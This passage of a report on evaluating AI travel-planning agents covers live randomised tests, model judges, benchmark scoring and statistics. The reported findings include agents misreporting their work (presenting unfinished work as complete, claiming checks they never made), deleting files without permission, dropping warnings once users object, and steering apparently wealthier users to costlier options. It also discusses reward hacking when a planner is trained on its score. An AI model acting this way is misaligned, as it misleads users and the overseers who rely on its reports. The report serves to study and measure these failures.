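Reweighting is much harder to apply to complete itineraries than to hotels or news articles. A planner that chose evenly among the 59,400 acceptable Lisbon plans would produce each one about 17 times in a million requests, so a log would contain hardly any examples of the plans a new system prefers. Reweighting is therefore more useful for one decision within a trip, such as which hotel to show first, than for the whole trip.

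### Agent Arena's randomised sessions

Arena, whose main rankings rely on votes, also runs randomised tests of agents in real use. In Agent Arena, people use agents for their own work, and the site randomly picks each session's orchestrator, the model that decides which tools to call. Arena plans to randomise other parts of the agent, such as the tools and the harness.

For each signal, the effect of a model is:

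effect = average result in sessions with that model − average result with a model picked evenly from all those tested

If 60% of tasks succeed with one model and the baseline is 52%, its effect is +8 points. Arena works this out for each signal separately, gives recent sessions more weight and averages the results. The first version used five signals:

| Signal | What Arena measured in June 2026 |
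|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
| Praise or complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after an error on the command line |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist |

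In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks. About 17,000 of these involved planning and brainstorming, though not necessarily for trips. Users tended to hand over a whole job in their first message, then take back some control after seeing the first response. Arena also found that some models with low list prices were expensive in practice because they took more steps or their users needed more turns.

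Two of the findings show why a user's approval can be misleading. Agents usually covered every part of a request, but they sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A parent might click "approve" on a Lisbon plan without knowing that the agent never checked the opening hours. Agents that disagreed with a user also tended to sound firm and then give in. For example, an agent might warn that a day is too full for a 4-year-old, then drop the point as soon as the parents object.

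Arena's Alignment Index, published in October 2026, compares 27 models on such failures over 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, but Arena reports that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made.

Random assignment did not protect two of the original signals from a basic flaw. Steerability counted only what happened after a user's correction, and bash recovery only what happened after an error. Suppose each of two models handles 100 sessions:

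| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a mistake | 10 | 40 |
| Mistakes fixed after a correction | 5 | 28 |
| Share fixed | 50% | 70% |
| Sessions left with a mistake | 5 | 12 |

The old steerability score would have favoured B, although A left fewer than half as many users with a faulty result. The full groups of sessions were comparable, but the sessions with mistakes were not, because the model had affected which sessions contained mistakes. In September and October, Arena changed both signals to give credit for getting things right the first time. Many models moved in the rankings when Arena introduced the new command-line score, so Agent Arena rankings from before and after these changes are not directly comparable. Arena revised the leaderboard again in November.

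### Booking.com's trip planner

Booking.com's published method for its AI Trip Planner grades real conversations with a model judge. ZenML's *AI Agent Evaluation Framework for Travel and Accommodation Platform* (2026) summarises the company's account. The main score for a conversation is:

task completion = requested tasks completed ÷ tasks requested

The judge reads the whole dialogue, a list of tasks the planner should be able to handle, and the product's rules. If a parent asks for a hotel, its cancellation terms and whether it has a cot, and the planner handles only the first two, the score is 67%. The same judge also identifies the tasks, which is cheaper than using two judges, but if it misses the question about the cot, the score rises to 100%.

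A program also tests whether each of the planner's tool calls has a valid name and the right kinds of input, and a prepared set of tasks shows whether the agent picks the right tool. The team tests consistency by rewording a request several times. The company's speakers at PyData Amsterdam (2025) also listed task completion, tool use and consistency in their talk outline.

Booking.com also requires an agent to beat simpler systems, such as a single prompt or a fixed chain of prompts, without adding too much cost or delay. The decision to use an agent also depends on the number of users, since a 1% improvement for a million people helps about 10,000 of them, while a 20% improvement for 500 people helps 100.

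MLOps Community's *LLM Evaluation* (2025), a reprint of a company article, describes how Booking.com's engineers build their judges. People first label 500 to 1,000 examples that represent real use. The engineers adjust the judge's instructions using half of the examples and test the judge on the other half. They use a strong model as the judge during development and a cheaper one to monitor the live product. A dashboard tracks measures such as user frustration and alerts the team to sudden changes.

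This is a practical way to notice that a planner has got worse, but neither account gives a booking rate for the Trip Planner or reports how its users' trips went. ZenML describes task completion as usually a good proxy for business impact. That assumption is worth testing, because Booking.com found with about 150 earlier models that better model performance did not always bring better business results. It measured those results with randomised trials, and the same kind of trial could show whether a higher task-completion score leads to more bookings that travellers keep.

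### Following travellers on the trip

None of the live tests above followed travellers through a holiday, although companies can collect evidence later. Haldar and colleagues mention Airbnb models that predict whether a guest will give a stay five stars, but that rating covers the accommodation rather than the whole itinerary.

A field study could randomly assign families to one of two planners and ask them each evening to rate that day of the trip. If families' average ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, about 175 families per planner would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. The researchers would have to include families who abandoned their plan halfway, since people tend to abandon exhausting plans.

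Missing replies would be a bigger problem. Suppose 70 of 100 families would rate their trip 4 and the other 30 would rate it 2, for an average of 3.4. If half of the unhappy families never answer, the average rises to 3.65. Missing replies could therefore raise a bad planner's score by almost as much as the difference the study was designed to detect.

### Consent and repeat tests

A travel request can reveal a child's disability, a medical appointment or the dates when a house will be empty. Qu and colleagues say they log requests only with explicit consent, remove names and contact details, leave out requests with obvious personal information and restrict access to the raw logs. They conclude that no one could identify a user from what remains. That is plausible for requests that give only a destination and a number of days, but less certain for free-form requests, where several ordinary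 details together can identify a family. Users who agree to have their requests logged have also not necessarily agreed to be given the worse of two planners.

The risks grow when an agent can read private records. Since October 2026, Arena has let people connect Gmail and Google Calendar to its agents. A session may then include messages from friends or relatives who never agreed to take part in a test.

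Outside researchers can rarely repeat these experiments. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) points out that production systems are proprietary, so no one else can check how a company set up an A/B test or whether its results are right. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, a 2026 survey, says live testing is still largely out of reach for academics. Offline tests remain dominant partly because other teams can rerun them.

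According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation. They still can't rerun the sessions with the same people. Even the company running a travel test couldn't repeat it exactly, because prices and available rooms would have changed by the following month.

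## Combining the methods in one travel benchmark

Live tests show what travellers do, but no one can rerun them, so a developer who wants to compare this month's planner with next month's also needs a fixed set of tasks. No single method can grade a whole Lisbon trip. To combine several, a benchmark's designers have to decide which requests to include, who grades what, how to turn the grades into one number and how far to trust that number.

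### Which requests to include

*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare and managing money, shows one way to choose tasks. It began with two collections of surveys on how people spend their days, the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study. Hours alone would have been a poor guide, because people spend about a third of their lives asleep and no assistant can do that for them. Choosing health insurance, on the other hand, may take only an evening but affect the whole year.

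The team therefore asked Americans the most they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant to help with each of up to 30 activities. It capped the answers for each activity at the 95th percentile, so that a few enormous bids could not decide the result, and then set a target:

tasks for an activity = 800 × its share of total willingness to pay, rounded down

This produced 702 tasks, with at least one for each of 148 activities. The published scores come from a set of 169 tasks. Travel accounts for $28 billion (1.6%) of the $1,746 billion that Americans would supposedly pay per year. If the 169 tasks follow those proportions, only two or three are about travel, so a LifeVal score is very little evidence about trip planning. The procedure would still work for a travel benchmark, whose designers could ask what people would pay for help with visas, itineraries or cancelled flights.

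OpenAI's announcement mentions 3,995 survey respondents and the paper 3,837, but the team kept only the 1,826 who passed five checks of attention and understanding. The team had matched the original sample to the American population, but the remaining respondents may not match it as well. They also had to put a price on a product that doesn't exist. Their answers agreed only moderately with outside measures such as household spending and wages (R² of about 0.4). The team takes this as a sign that willingness to pay captures something different, but noisy answers would also weaken the agreement.

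Designers can also start from what people already ask agents to do. 張 (2026) reports in *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* that ShellBench draws on more than 10 million anonymised agent interactions. The OpenClaw Foundation released the benchmark in November 2026 with partners including the University of California, Berkeley. In its 90 scored tasks, the agent works among a median of 188 files, some outdated or misleading. Logs show what people actually ask for, but Yang and colleagues point out that they leave out things people haven't yet thought to ask for.

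For travel, logs could set the proportion of each type of request, and a survey could cover what the logs miss. If 400 test requests followed the mix that Qu and colleagues found at Trip.com, about 90 would include ticked preferences, 157 would give little more than a destination and trip length, and 153 would describe the trip in free text.

Strict proportions leave too few requests from people with rare needs. If 2% of travellers use a wheelchair, they get 8 of the 400 requests. With 8 requests, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 18 percentage points. With 60, the standard error falls to 6.5 points. The overall score can still weight those 60 as 2% of the total, so the extra requests don't distort it.

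### Who grades what

Each requirement should go to the cheapest method that can judge it well enough. For the Lisbon family, the division might look like this:

| Requirement | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The trip costs at most 3,000 euros | Program | Wrong prices in the sandbox |
| Each museum is open during the visit | Program | Outdated hours |
| The hotel's web page supports the plan's description | Model compares the two | Small changes in numbers slip through |
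| The agent asks whether the budget includes flights | Simulated parent, with a model judge reading the dialogue | Real parents are less cooperative |
| The hotel knows about a late arrival | Program finds the message, model reads it | The mock hotel accepts what a real one would not |
| The pace suits a 4-year-old | Model judge with a rubric, checked by parents | The judge follows the rubric, but the rubric is wrong |
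| The family is glad it went | Survey of real travellers | Few replies, months later |

Splitting a requirement between a program and a judge can save money. The program can check whether each day has 90 free minutes after lunch. The judge then needs to review only the plans that pass, deciding whether the family could rest in that time or would spend it on a bus.

LifeVal combines several of these methods. OpenAI's announcement of 2 November did not explain the grading (박, 2026, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*), but the paper, dated 5 November, does. GPT-5.6 Sol scores each rubric item separately. It receives the model's answer, any files the model made, the user's past conversations and a record of changes to the test environment, and it may give credit only for actions that the model completed. A second GPT-5.6 grader checks for cheating through the environment's internal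 interfaces and reduces the score to 0 if it finds any. Outsiders still can't rerun the test without the full task set and the scoring code, which were not available to them at launch, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*.

LifeVal got its rubrics from people who had done the task several times and had lived with the results for more than a year. Each person also supplied real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. A travel benchmark could recruit parents who have taken small children to Lisbon and know which days went wrong. Their rubrics would be closer to how a family judges a plan after the trip than any a designer could write without having gone, though each would reflect one family's experience.

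### Checking the graders and correcting their scores

To test the main grader, 17 people marked GPT-5.5's work on 30 LifeVal tasks. They gave it 83.61% on average, and the grader gave it 84.20%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the correlation between the two sets of marks, 0.864, is more informative. The grader's marks account for about three quarters of the variation in the human marks (0.864² = 0.75).

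That is good agreement on a small sample, but the sample contains only GPT-5.5's work. The grader also marks work by GPT-5.6, the model it runs on, and Pombal and colleagues found that many judges score their own output too highly. People would have to mark some of GPT-5.6's work too to show whether this grader does the same.

Human marks can also correct a judge's scores. Suppose a model judge grades the pace of all 400 plans from one system and gives an average of 72 out of 100. Parents then grade a random 60 of those plans. On these 60, the judge averages 73 and the parents 66, so the judge is 7 points too generous:

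corrected average = 72 − (73 − 66) = 65

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, its errors have a standard deviation of 12, and the two are unrelated, the corrected average has a standard error of √(18²/400 + 12²/60), or 1.8 points. The parents' 60 grades alone would give 2.8 points. Designers should make this correction separately for each system, since a judge may overrate some systems more than others.

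### An average and a gate

The next step is to combine the grades, and the choice of formula can decide which plan wins. Suppose two plans for the Lisbon family receive these grades:

| | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints met | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Facts correct | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Fit with the family | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 90% | 82% |
| Score with a gate | | 0% | 82% |

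Plan A meets four of its five hard constraints but costs 3,500 euros, which is over the 3,000-euro limit. A weighted average lets its pleasant days make up for that. A gate, like ACE's hurdles, gives 0 to any plan that breaks a hard constraint, so Plan B wins. This is the right result if the parents can't spend more than the limit.

Gates need very reliable checks. If a plan has to pass five gates and each wrongly fails a sound plan 2% of the time, about 10% of sound plans will score 0. A gate therefore suits a calculation that a program can do, but not a model's opinion about pace. The constraint must also be strict, because a gate would give 0 to a plan that was 20 euros over budget, even though many families would accept it.

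Gated scores are also noisier. Suppose ungated scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the gate drops half the plans to 0 and the rest still average 85, the standard deviation rises to 43 points, and the benchmark needs nearly 19 times as many tasks for the same precision. A benchmark can publish the gated score for travellers and the ungated average to show developers whether a weak system is improving.

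### TripScore's single reward

*TripScore*, Qu and colleagues' benchmark, uses a gate and an average in the same formula. It has 22 constraints in four groups. The first two groups, on format and common sense, act as gates:

| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks a format rule, for example by inventing a hotel | −3 |
| Passes on format but breaks a commonsense rule, such as opening hours | 1 − 1 = 0 |
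| Passes both groups | 1 + 1 + quality, where quality is between 0 and 1 |

Quality is a weighted average of general merits, such as short distances between stops, and fit with the traveller's preferences. A plan that passes both gates always scores at least 2, so an impossible plan cannot outscore a possible one, however high its quality.

However, the gates enforce only the requirements that designers put in them. *TripScore* treats budget as a preference, and for real free-form requests it uses a model judge to rate how well the plan does what the user asked, on a scale of 1 to 5. A 3,500-euro Lisbon plan could lose every preference point and still score above 2, so budget belongs in the gate for this family.

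To set the weights, Qu and colleagues showed 1,468 pairs of plans to travel experts, with three experts judging each pair. They then searched for the weights that most often gave the higher score to the plan the majority preferred. The resulting score agrees with the experts 60.75% of the time, less often than two experts agree with each other (71.69%). This is still well above chance, since the published kappa of 0.54 implies that experts would agree by chance on about 38% of pairs. That chance rate suggests that the experts could also call a tie.

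### Training on the score

A single number can also be the training goal. Qu and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model writes several plans for the same request. Training then makes plans that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose four plans score −3, 0, 2.4 and 2.6, and only the last two are valid. Both valid plans score far above the average of 0.5, so the model mainly learns to write valid plans. Once all four are valid, the model learns from small differences in quality. Qu and colleagues found that this training generally made itineraries more feasible than either prompting or training on example plans did. The planner they later trained on their own rules also did well with Trip.com's users.

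But the score becomes a weaker measure of quality once a system has trained on it. Suppose a plan's score is its true quality plus an unrelated grading error, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 16 plans will be about 2.5 points above average, and half of that lead will come from grading error.

Training can have worse effects than this, because some errors are consistent and a model can learn to produce them. *TripScore* rewards plans that use the whole day before an evening journey and include famous landmarks. A planner trained on those rules could learn to schedule a monument visit during the 4-year-old's nap time. To detect this, developers need a measure that is not used in training, such as ratings from parents. If the reward rises but the parents' ratings do not, the model is learning to satisfy the scoring rules without getting better at planning holidays.

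### How many tasks a ranking needs

With *n* tasks and a pass rate of *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Huang and colleagues use 77 tasks in EverydayBench, so the top pass rate of 54.55% has a standard error of 5.7 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate could be from 43% to 66%.

GPT-6.1 Sol passed 49.35% of the same tasks, which is four fewer tasks than the leaders passed. If each system had attempted its own random set of 77 tasks, the 5.2-point gap would have a standard error of 8.0 points, so the gap isn't statistically significant in an unpaired test.

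Both systems did the same tasks, which allows a more sensitive paired test. This test uses only the tasks that one system passed and the other failed. In the case most favourable to the leader, there are four such tasks and the leader passed them all. If two equally good systems differed on four tasks, one of them would still win all four 12.5% of the time, which is the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. Even with a paired test, this lead is too small to settle which system is better.

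To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap near 50%, an unpaired comparison needs:

tasks per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a paired comparison, the share of tasks that only one of the two systems passes replaces 2 × 0.25:

| Share of tasks that only one system passes | Tasks needed |
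|---|---|
| 50% | 1,570 |
| 30% | 940 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 10% | 310 |

A travel benchmark with 400 tasks could therefore detect a 5-point gap only between systems that mostly pass and fail the same requests. The analysis also has to account for the number of comparisons. The 23 configurations that Huang and colleagues tested form 253 pairs. If all 23 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would still be expected to produce about 13 significant differences.

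Near-copies of a request provide less information than the same number of separate requests. Suppose the 400 tasks are 100 trips in four versions each, and the results for any two versions of the same trip have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of tasks is then 400 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 160.

### Repeated runs and LifeVal's margins

Running each task several times reduces one source of error but not the other. Suppose that a system's success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that results on a single task vary between runs with one of 40. For 77 tasks, the standard errors are:

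| Runs per task | Counting only differences between runs | Counting the choice of tasks too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 4 | 2.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 16 | 1.1 points | 3.6 points |

Most leaderboard readers want to know how a system would do on other requests of the same kind, so the last column is the right one for them. The middle column is right for someone who only wants to know how the system does on these 77 tasks.

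LifeVal's published margins are of the first type, because the team resamples the attempts at each task but not the tasks themselves. The margins are therefore too narrow for a claim about everyday tasks in general. According to figures that 박 extracted from the charts in OpenAI's announcement, the average share of rubric credit rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 73.0% for GPT-5.4, then more slowly to 77.4% for GPT-5.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.6 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

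OpenAI's choice of 169 tasks could explain the last step of 0.6 points, but the full rise of 31 points is far too large for that. If the difference between the two models' scores on a task has a standard deviation of 15 points, their average gap has a standard error of 15 ÷ √169, or about 1.2 points. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 scores 0.1 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and costs $9.65 per attempt instead of $20.04, so the difference in price is much better established than any difference in quality.

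The same caution applies to overlapping margins elsewhere. On one leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the top two models score 81.1% ± 2.0 and 80.0% ± 2.1. If these are 95% margins, the unpaired margin on the 1.1-point gap is √(2.0² + 2.1²), or 2.9 points, so only a paired test could show whether the first model is really better.

Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a system is consistent. 林 (2026) reports in *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成* that GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of its ShellBench runs but succeeded in all three attempts less than half the time.

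### Leaked tasks and old prices

A benchmark loses value when its tasks leak into models' training data, a problem called contamination. If a system has a true pass rate of 50% but has learned the answers to 10% of the tasks, it will score 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55%. The extra 5 points are as large as the lead that takes 1,570 tasks to detect.

The rubrics for open-ended tasks can leak, even though the tasks have no stored answers. A model that has been exposed to the rubric for the Lisbon trip will mention the nap, whether or not it would otherwise have accounted for the children's routine. To limit this, designers can publish some tasks as examples, keep the rest private and replace part of the private set every few months.

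New tasks may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so the old and new scores need to be linked. Suppose a reference planner passes 60% of 75 retired tasks and 54% of their replacements. The new tasks appear to be 6 points harder. Because the comparison covers only these particular tasks, the only variation that matters is between runs, which repeated runs reduce, so they are worth the money here. With the 40-point spread used above, 16 runs per task would give the 6-point difference a standard error of 1.6 points.

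The reference planner must have finished training before anyone published the retired tasks. Otherwise, the drop might mean that the planner had seen the retired tasks. A model with downloadable weights is the safer choice, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. Each new task should also come with a plan that earns full marks, as in TREK, to show that a perfect score is possible.

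The data behind the tasks also goes out of date. *TripScore* uses a snapshot from August 2025. LifeVal replaces most live websites with simulated ones, but its web searches use a stored copy of the web that can still change between runs. EverydayBench checks live pages, so it has to grade outputs promptly. A travel benchmark could use frozen data for its main ranking and a small live set, graded the same day, to test whether planners can find current information.

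### What the number measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. A benchmark with 10,000 tasks and flawless graders could distinguish planners to a fraction of a point and still lack construct validity, for example if it was presented as a test of holiday quality but measured only the ability to fill a timetable.

A reader can check several things without access to the tasks:

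| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Which requests did the designers leave out? | *TripScore* drops real requests of fewer than 10 words, although many travellers write very little |
| Are the published examples typical? | Three of LifeVal's public examples scored between 90.4% and 98.0%, well above any model's average |
| Did the developer use the test to improve its own models? | OpenAI used LifeVal in this way for a year |
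| How much does the harness matter? | Changing it moved one model's ShellBench score by nearly 10 points |
| What did the result cost? | GPT-6 Astra led ShellBench with 62.5% at $1.01 per run, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at $0.17 |
| What harm does the average hide? | 15.7% of ShellBench runs broke at least one safety requirement |

Designers can go further by removing something the score is supposed to depend on. Yang and colleagues did this with LifeVal, which they present as a test of personalised help based on real ChatGPT histories. Scores fell substantially when they removed the task writers' extra notes, but changed only slightly when they removed the past conversations and memories.

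On LifeVal, models met 55.8% of the criteria that depended on the notes, but only 33.3% of those that depended on past conversations. When the team moved facts from the notes into the conversations, the first figure fell to 41.5%. The team also reviewed the conversation-based criteria that the model had met every time, and each time the model could have found the fact elsewhere or guessed it from a conversation's title. A high LifeVal score is therefore good evidence that a model can use personal facts it is given directly, but weak evidence that it can find them in years of old chats. For the Lisbon family, a designer could delete the conversation in which the parents mentioned the nap. If the score stays the same, it doesn't measure whether the planner retrieves that fact from the conversation.

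The opposite test changes something that should make no difference. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users with different personal details. Eight of the agents systematically picked more expensive options for users who seemed wealthier, even though the requests were identical, and more capable models did no better. Some agents did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Agents could also infer wealth from emails unrelated to the task.

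An ordinary travel score could miss this. Suppose two families send the same request for the cheapest suitable trip under 3,000 euros, and one family's inbox contains a bill from a private school. If the planner offers that family a trip for 2,900 euros and the other family an equally suitable trip for 2,100, both plans are within budget and might earn the same marks for pace and factual accuracy. A benchmark that includes such pairs can report the 800-euro difference separately.
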